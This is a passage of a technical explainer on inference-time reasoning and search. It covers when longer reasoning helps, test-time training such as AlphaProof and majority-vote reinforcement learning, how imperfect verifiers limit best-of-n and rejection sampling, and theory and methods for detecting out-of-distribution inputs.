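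Another test used trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One prompt mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. The models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more irrelevant material, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. An input can therefore look very familiar but lie outside the training regime, and the resemblance directs the extra reasoning at the wrong problem.

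In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. This shift mostly stopped when the prompt included other students' details and grades, which gave the model examples to check its assumptions against.

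Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning got longer. Accuracy also varied between models. On the counting task with irrelevant code, for instance, o3 became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

### What reasoning can and cannot recover from memory

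Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the prompt, however long a model thinks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without internet access. At its highest setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 gained over six points on one set when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had cut off its reasoning. Raising the limit to 2,048 brought no further gain.

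Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned more. On one set of questions, their share rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For 95% of its new errors, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one trace, it suggested that an award "maybe" dated from 2005, invented supporting details, and then confidently answered 2005. A few models made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often.

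The theoretical part of the paper explains why accuracy levels off. Let A be the correct answer to a question of this kind, M the trained model and R the response after any amount of reasoning. All that R can reveal about A has to come through M, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning processes the information in the model and can't add to it. The limit matters less in chess or mathematics, where the rules or axioms already determine the answer and the difficulty lies in working it out.

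The inequality also allows improvement when a model stores a fact but can't retrieve it directly. A model that has learned "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" from separate documents may fail to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded, even though it would easily do so if both sentences were in the prompt. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) studied whether reasoning can overcome this failure. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to recall relevant facts in its reasoning before answering.

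The trained model combined separate facts much better than models without this reasoning, and on some questions it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues then tested it on a second collection of facts, which it had memorised but never practised reasoning about, and it did about as well as on the first. A competing method, which adds the implied facts to the training data, gave no measurable improvement on the second collection. The model had learned a way of computing that carried over to new material, but the two collections had a similar structure, so the kinds of inference were mostly familiar.

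Naming a person from a description remained hard when the model had learned only to give the description from the name. The reasoning model searched for the answer by proposing candidate names, recalling each person's description and comparing it with the question. This worked far better than chance, but the model often misjudged its own candidates and did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

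### Training on the problem at hand

When a model lacks the skill a problem needs, an alternative to longer reasoning is to change its weights before it answers. In the regression example, longer reasoning increases the number of steps k, while further training can change the scale γ so that each step is the right length. Similarly, training AlphaZero on Penrose's chess positions worked much better than having it search them.

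AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies test-time training to formal mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a 3-billion-parameter network that proposes proof steps and estimates how many more steps a proof needs. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's tries the proposed steps in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The main training used about 80 million formal problems. If the search still can't solve a new problem, AlphaProof trains on that problem as follows:

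1. A generator writes a large number of related problems, such as simpler or more general versions of the original.
2. The network and the search try to prove or disprove them.
3. Lean checks the results, and the network trains on the successful attempts.
4. The improved network tackles harder variants and the original problem.

The easier variants give the network successes to learn from when it has none on the original problem. They also shift its training distribution towards that problem, so methods that were once too improbable for the search to reach become likely.

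The computation required is very large. Hubert and colleagues measure it in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Increasing the search from two TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours per problem raised the success rate by over 10 percentage points on both past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and university competition problems. Test-time training added another 15 points on both sets, but it took hundreds of TPU days per problem.

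That comparison favours training, because the search stopped at 12 TPU hours. If search had kept gaining the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, 300 TPU days per problem would have added roughly 11 points. On this rough estimate, training was still the better use of the compute, but by less than the 15 points suggest. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computation.

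AlphaProof can train on its own attempts because Lean tells it which ones are correct. Most questions have no such checker. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a way to train without one, which uses the model's own majority vote:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. The most common answer becomes the provisional correct answer.
3. Each attempt that agrees with it earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
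4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and the process repeats.

According to *TTRL*, the trained model can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true answers. Each round requires many samples per question and a weight update, but the model can train on a whole set of questions at once, which spreads the computation across them.

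The most common answer may be wrong. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. In a vote among 64 attempts, the right answer wins about one time in six, and among 1,000 it almost never wins. More samples make the vote more stable but not more accurate. Training then makes the mistake more common, so the next vote favours it even more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this cycle and tries to break it by checking answers with external tools. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts only strong majorities and also uses some answers as negative examples.

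This problem is probably worse on unfamiliar inputs, where a model's mistakes may all go in the same direction. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as lacking a formal framework for determining when a model's own labels are reliable.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the influence of the majority with a method called DARE. It rewards an answer y by

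r(y) = p̂(y) + α (1 − n(y)/M)(1 − u(y)).

Here n(y) is the number of attempts out of M that gave y, and u(y) measures how uncertain the model was while writing them. The first term, p̂(y), is the answer's share of the vote, with confident attempts weighted more. The second is a bonus for rare answers that the model gave confidently, and α sets its size. DARE also discards answers with a very small share. In an example from the paper, the correct answer appears four times and a wrong one seven times, so a majority vote gives the correct answer no reward. DARE gives it 0.24 plus the bonus.

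Du and colleagues tested two small models on five sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model and test | Original model | Majority-vote training | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of five tests | 24.5% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 11.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of five tests | 32.7% | 46.6% | 48.6% |

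The averages in the table are calculated from the individual scores. The paper's own averages for the trained models are about two points higher, which doesn't match those scores. Most of the improvement comes from majority-vote training, and DARE adds two to three points on average. The AIME has only 30 problems, so DARE's four-point gain there is about one more problem solved.

Each model trained on the same questions it was tested on, but never saw the correct answers. Majority-vote training on one set of questions also improved results on almost all the other sets, and DARE usually added another two to five points. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But DARE's reward comes entirely from the model's own answers and confidence, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently.

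## What happens when the verifier is also outside its training regime?

When the policy and the verifier both fail on an unfamiliar input, extra search tends to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. An exact verifier avoids this because its rule holds for every input. Many problems have no exact verifier, and a learned one does the most harm when correct candidates are rare, which is when a system most needs search.

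### Problems with an exact check

Formal proofs, such as those AlphaProof writes in Lean, can be checked exactly. So can solutions to satisfiability problems, which ask for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes a set of conditions all hold. Finding such an assignment can take exponential time, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions. Some program specifications are just as easy to check. For example, a program has sorted a list correctly if the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

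The best move in a Go position usually has no such check. For open-ended advice, nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Systems then rely on learned verifiers, such as a value network or a language model that grades answers, or on partial checks, such as unit tests that run a program on only a few sample inputs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers because they never accept a wrong answer. Unit tests and language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers. Verifiers can also reject correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. Rejecting a correct answer is usually a smaller problem than accepting a wrong one, since the system can generate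 another answer.

An exact verifier also shows when the policy has failed. Suppose the policy never produces the right answer to some problem. The system can then try 300 candidates, reject them all and report that it has no answer. These failures suggest that the policy's chance of success per attempt is below 1%, because at 1% it would have had a 95% chance of succeeding by then. The system could respond with a heavier search or, like AlphaProof, by training on the problem. A learned verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would have a 95% chance of accepting at least one of the same 300 candidates, and the system would then return a wrong answer as a solution.

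### How many accepted answers are right

In rejection sampling, a system draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, T the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use Bayes' rule to show that, for a given question, the accepted answer is right with probability

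Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)),

and that the system draws on average

1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

candidates before it stops. The table applies both formulas to a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates.

| Correct candidates (p) | Wrong candidates accepted (F) | Accepted answers that are right | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 53 |
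| 1% | 5% | 15% | 17 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% | 99 |

The first formula doesn't contain the number of candidates, so drawing more of them can't improve the accuracy of the accepted answer. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F, which is 90 in the rows with F at 1%. If the odds start at 3 to 7, an accepted answer is very likely to be right, but if they start at 1 to 99, it is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

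An unfamiliar input is likely to lower p and raise F, and both changes make the accepted answer less reliable. The number of candidates the system checks gives little warning of this. At p = 1%, the worse verifier stops after 17 candidates on average and the better one after 53, because the worse one accepts a wrong answer sooner.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies this on programming problems, using artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Varying the verifier's strength separates failures to generate a correct program from failures to select it. By the formula above, a verifier that accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of wrong ones raises accuracy from p = 30% to 63%, but from p = 1% to only 4%.

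### Why later answers are worse

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used language models to generate many programs for each task and the collections' standard unit tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of tests to determine which of the accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so they accepted a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers.

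Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited compute.

The researchers then penalized wrong answers. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost c points, and finding no acceptable program within K attempts scored 0. With c at 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four reported models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Accuracy fell with more attempts because the tasks varied in difficulty. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs were wrong.

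For example, suppose p is 50% for half of the problems and 1% for the other half, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Answers accepted on the first attempt are right 97% of the time, because nearly all of them belong to easy problems. This falls to 83% on the fifth attempt, 76% on the sixth, and eventually 48%. Accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), or 80% when c is 4, so the system should stop after five attempts.

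Stopping early therefore limits the damage, but it requires knowing how harmful a mistake is and how difficulty varies between problems. It also leaves the hard problems unanswered. If every problem is hard, as it may be in an unfamiliar domain, even the first accepted answer is right only 48% of the time, and the best number of attempts is zero. Stroebl and colleagues also found that when mistakes did little harm, the best number of attempts varied a lot between model families, for reasons they couldn't identify.

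### Setting a stricter threshold

Many learned verifiers give each answer a score, and the system accepts scores above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. The curve that plots T against F for every threshold is called the ROC curve. A stricter threshold uses more candidates and can make the accepted answers more accurate, but Dorner and colleagues prove that there is usually a limit. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches

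sp / (sp + 1 − p),

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at its strictest end. This slope measures how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. With s at 90 and p at 1%, the limit is 48%, however much compute the system uses. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows.

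Tests with a few samples don't reveal this limit, because accuracy at low compute depends on the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer school mathematics questions and used two larger Qwen models as verifiers. Accuracy was the same with either verifier when there were few samples, but differed increasingly as the number of samples grew.

Best-of-n can also get worse as n grows. For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave, which means a higher score goes with a lower chance of being right in some range. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer with a quirk that earns it the top score. Best-of-10 picks such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always. KataGo's value network has a weakness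 of this kind, since it predicts a near-certain win for the player whose ring of stones is doomed.

Training the model against the same verifier may not help either. In reinforcement learning, a penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the original. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is the verifier's acceptance, the ideal trained model's output approaches that of rejection sampling as this penalty shrinks to zero. They suggest that the trained model may therefore have the same limit on accuracy.

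### The optimizer's curse

Even a verifier with no systematic bias usually overrates the answer it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an organisation estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Suppose three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options the excess is about 2.0 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Among equally good candidates, the highest score goes to the one with the largest error in its favour, so a wider search tends to select larger errors.

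If the candidates really are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm beyond disappointment. The cost appears when their quality varies. Let true quality have a standard deviation of 1 and the verifier's errors a standard deviation of e. Among 1,000 candidates, the winner's true quality is on average

3.24 / √(1 + e²)

above the mean of all candidates, while its score is 3.24 · √(1 + e²) above the mean. With e at 1, the winner is 2.3 better than the average candidate and its score is 4.6 above the average. If an unfamiliar input raises e to 3, the winner is only 1.0 better but its score is 10.2 above the average. The verifier's largest scores can therefore appear where it is least reliable.

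Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule before choosing. In this example, that means dividing each score's distance from the mean by 1 + e². If e is the same for all candidates, the adjustment makes the expectations more realistic but doesn't change the ranking. If e varies, the choice can change. A candidate that scores 3 with e at 2 has an adjusted score of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with e at 0.5 has an adjusted score of 1.6 and should be chosen. The method requires accurate estimates of the errors. Values of e measured on familiar inputs will be too small for unfamiliar candidates, so their scores will be adjusted too little.

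### How best-of-n fails and what pessimism can fix

With normally distributed errors, more candidates never make the winner worse on average. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can become steadily worse when the errors follow other patterns. They compare it with a good policy that serves as a benchmark. If quality ranges from 0 to 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-n falls short of the benchmark by at most

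C/n + √(n·ε²).

Here C measures how rarely the system's policy produces the benchmark's answers. For answers that are either right or wrong, C can be as low as 1/p. The verifier's mean squared error, ε², is averaged over the policy's answers to the given question.

The first term falls as n grows because the system becomes more likely to draw a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as it was under the policy. A verifier error too rare to affect average performance can therefore determine which answer is chosen. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the guarantee is worthless. If C rises to 100 and ε to 0.05, as might happen on an unfamiliar input, no choice of n brings the total below 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems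 in which the loss does grow with √n.

Their remedy, called InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't automatically choose the highest score. It aims to return an answer y with probability

π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β),

where π(y) is the answer's probability under the policy and r(y) is its score. The method works in three steps:

1. It draws a set of candidates and scores them.
2. It uses the scores to find the cutoff λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ have no chance of selection.
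3. It accepts or rejects candidates at random so that the returned answer follows the formula closely.

The parameter β controls how far the method can move from the policy. If the highest possible score is 1, no answer can become more than (1 − λ)/β times as probable as it was under the policy. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this limit, whereas in best-of-n the limit is n. With a good choice of β, the shortfall is at most about √(C·ε²), or 0.03 in the first example. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

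The best β depends on C and ε, which the system normally doesn't know. Caution also can't make up for missing information, because even the smallest achievable shortfall grows as good answers become rarer or the verifier becomes less accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four learned verifiers. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic method used its most successful β.

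| Verifier | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point, so only the first row shows a clear difference between the methods. Pessimism prevented a loss with the worst verifier but didn't make that verifier useful. A better verifier made far more difference than a better selection rule. The drop with OASST also fits Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which implies that the ROC curve wasn't concave for at least some questions.

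### When the candidates change

A verifier's error rates depend on the answers it judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Both can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 83% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

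An unfamiliar domain could combine the disadvantages of both models. A strong language model may rarely be right about the subject but still write fluent, plausible answers, so p would be low and F high.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding more language-model judges can make wrong answers more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. The same happens in a majority vote among a model's own answers, where extra votes make a shared mistake more likely to win. Judges trained on similar data probably share the most blind spots on inputs that the data barely covered.

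The paper recommends measuring the verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes, and the same reasoning applies when the subject changes. But measuring error rates requires answers already known to be right or wrong, which are hard to collect for a domain that nobody anticipated. The experiments by Stroebl, Huang and Dorner used standard mathematics, science and programming problems. They show how much damage a given error rate does, but they did not measure how a verifier's error rates change between a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one.

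Errors can also build up when a verifier judges each step of an answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts by observing that seemingly harmless errors in such a verifier can lead to catastrophic failure as the answer grows. If the verifier guides each step correctly 95% of the time, it guides all 20 steps of an answer correctly only 36% of the time. The paper studies backtracking, in which the system can delete recent steps and try again. Backtracking can repair a bad step only if the verifier later scores the answer low enough to trigger the deletion.

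### A verified proof and rejected papers

In 2026, an exact check settled a problem on which no training data could have contained the answer. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by hand. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it on four grounds:

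1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matches the expert-checked statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

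Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they don't depend on any assumption added in the code. None of these checks depends on whether the proof's ideas resemble earlier mathematics.

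Only the first ground still requires human judgement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass the other three. In this case, people had done that work well before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. An exact verifier thus moves the risk of error from judging each candidate to writing one specification, which experts can examine before the search begins.

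Open-ended work usually has no such specification. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In the authors' first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The rejections don't show whether the agents lacked good ideas or failed to recognise them. Expert review is too slow to guide a large search. If one paper in 100 were good, finding one would take 100 reviews on average. Replacing the experts with a learned reviewer would bring back the problem of false acceptances.

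Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that verifiability is a matter of degree. He argues that AI is also improving rapidly on tasks that are hard to verify and is only a couple of years behind on them, partly because skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over. His argument is mainly about how fast models improve. A better policy would raise p, which makes an imperfect verifier less dangerous, but the system would still need a way to catch the remaining errors.

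Designers can also use exact checks for parts of a task. *T1* (2025) adds a tool-based check that filters out wrong answers before a learned verifier chooses among the rest. It proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that accepting fewer wrong answers makes best-of-n more accurate. The benefit depends on how much of the answer a tool can check. A program could confirm a calculation or a formal proof in a research paper, but it would have no exact rule for judging whether the result was worth publishing.

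## Can a system tell that an input lies outside what it has learned?

A system can often recognise inputs that differ obviously from its training data, but no known method reliably identifies the inputs on which its policy is wrong. A system with an exact verifier can avoid this problem by checking its answer, whatever the input. Without one, a gated hybrid has to use indirect signs to decide whether to search, and some errors produce no such signs.

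### Unfamiliar, wrong, or worth searching

It is easy to confuse whether an input is unlike the training data, whether the policy is wrong on it, and whether search would give a better answer. Results from earlier sections show that the answers to these questions can differ.

| Problem | Unlike the training data? | Does the policy alone fail? | Does search help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld with up to 488 blocks, after training on fewer than 30 | Yes | No | No, it solves fewer problems |
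| PushWorld level 1, after training on level 0 | Yes | On 92% of puzzles | Yes, it solves 76% |
| Sokoban levels of the same size as in training | No | On 32% of levels | Yes, it solves them all |
| The starting position of seven-pile Nim | No | Yes, its prior is almost uniform | No, even with 4.2 million simulations |

A gate that triggered search only on unfamiliar inputs would use it in Blocksworld, where it does harm, and skip it on ordinary Sokoban levels, about a third of which the policy solves only with search.

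Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside this set, whether or not they resemble the training data. In their example, an image classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of very bright ones. Nobody can say exactly how bright an image must be to count as OOD, but whether the classifier is right has a clear answer. The classifier also gets some unaltered images wrong, and a perfect OOD detector would let all of those through.

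*VLA-Scope* (2026) tests how a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions handles seven kinds of change to the scene. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector recognised every changed camera view, and the robot failed in 77.5% of those runs. The detector recognised only 61% of changed layouts, but the robot failed less often with these, in 27.5% of runs.

Researchers increasingly treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors as separate tasks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses different monitors for the two tasks in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and another monitor to check that the aircraft is flying in the conditions the system was designed for. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that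 methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally do less well at detecting a model's errors.

### An impossibility theorem

Even the narrower task of recognising unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that sees n examples from a familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one. At test time, a share π of the inputs is unfamiliar. The learner must choose a rule that classifies the familiar inputs and flags the others. This task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is learnable if one algorithm's average error is within ε(n) of the best available rule's error, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every pair of distributions under consideration.

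Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have any pair of distributions, provided only that the available rules don't all flag exactly the same inputs. The difficulty comes from overlap between the two distributions. Suppose that a tenth of the familiar inputs fall in some region, along with all the unfamiliar ones, and that π is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Flagging the region gives an error rate of 0.1(1 − π), while accepting it gives π, so flagging is better only if π is above about 9%. A system can't learn which choice is better from its training data, because they contain no information about π or where the unfamiliar inputs will fall.

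A second theorem covers distributions that never overlap. OOD detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

1. For every input, at least one available rule flags it.
2. The rules have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs they can label in every possible way.
3. There is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Go has a finite number of positions, but far too many to list. Learnability guarantees success only with enough examples, which may be far more than anyone could collect.

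### When unfamiliar inputs are far away

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the usual definition of learnability is too strict because it requires a single limit on the number of examples that works for every pair of distributions. Their weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, still requires the algorithm to reach any chosen accuracy, but lets the number of examples it needs depend on the distribution.

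A system can't always learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even when the two never overlap. Suppose the familiar inputs are spread over all the numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and every unfamiliar input is the missing number. No finite sample of familiar inputs is enough to identify that number. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an error rate below π(1 − π), where π is the share of test inputs that are unfamiliar. This bound is 25% when half the test inputs are unfamiliar.

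A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if each one is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input. As the training set grows, it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, a single bound on the number of training examples needed holds for all such distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for some distributions that are closer together but have smoothly varying densities.

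The number of examples needed can still be enormous. In two dimensions, each training example covers a disc of radius τ, so the detector needs at least 32 to cover a square with sides of 10τ. To cover a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides, it needs at least 3.9 billion. Real images and game positions occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which reduces the number needed, but the method also needs a distance measure that separates inputs the policy handles well from those it misjudges. In Go, one stone can decide whether a group lives or dies, so a position that the policy misjudges may be a single stone away from a training position. If τ were low enough to exclude that position, the detector would accept only exact copies of training positions.

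### Judging a batch of inputs

A batch of test inputs can reveal a change in distribution that a single input can't. If a feature appears in 1% of training inputs, one test input with that feature is unremarkable, but if 20 out of 100 test inputs have it, the distribution has almost certainly changed. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each look normal to a classifier but be suspicious as a group. A guarantee for a batch is also less demanding, because it limits the average error and allows a few mistakes.

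Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use batches to certify a classifier. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either accepts the batch and outputs a classifier or rejects the batch. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

1. If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
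2. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts.

The second condition rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. No assumption about the test distribution is needed, but in this basic version the correct labels must follow the same rule in training and testing, and that rule must come from a known class.

One of their methods takes a batch of test inputs and estimates the average of each variable, of each product of two variables, and so on up to products of k variables. It rejects the batch if any average differs too much from its value in training. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of this kind. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs must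 therefore nearly agree on the test inputs. The proof requires low-degree polynomials that bound the correct rule closely from above and below.

With 100 variables and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million averages to check, which is feasible. Klivans and colleagues obtain efficient methods for small decision trees and for rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary. For some other classes, certification is much harder than ordinary learning. Learning a convex region in d dimensions takes roughly 2^√d steps, but any method that also certifies takes at least on the order of 2^d. When d is 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps without certification and 10³⁰ with it.

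Tests of this kind may also reject a harmless change. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) designed learners that accept a wide range of harmless changes. They also separated training from testing, so someone with little computing power can check whether an existing classifier suits a new batch of inputs. These results cover simple geometric rules and small circuits. Nothing comparable exists for a network like KataGo's.

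### Abstaining on part of a batch

Rejecting a whole batch is wasteful if only some of its inputs cause trouble. The Rejectron algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues abstains on individual inputs instead:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
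3. It abstains on all inputs where the two disagree.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs it hasn't already rejected.

The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, so the algorithm can choose it in the second step. If h's errors on inputs the algorithm hadn't rejected made up more than a fraction ε of the test batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would continue. So when it stops, the remaining errors make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. It stops after at most 1/ε rounds, because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

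With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of D, the best balance between errors and needless abstentions is at an ε of roughly

√(8D · ln(2n) / n).

The error rate on future inputs is then at most 2ε, and the algorithm abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution. For D = 10 and n = 100,000, these limits are about 20% and 10%. With ten million examples, they fall to about 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate √(D/n) for every class. They also show that such guarantees are impossible without unlabelled test inputs, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes.

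A hybrid could use abstention to trigger search on every rejected input. This suits work that arrives in bulk, such as a day's medical scans. It suits Go less well, because a program has to choose a move before it has seen a batch of similar positions.

### Scoring one input at a time

Most practical detectors therefore give each input a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. They use four main kinds of score.

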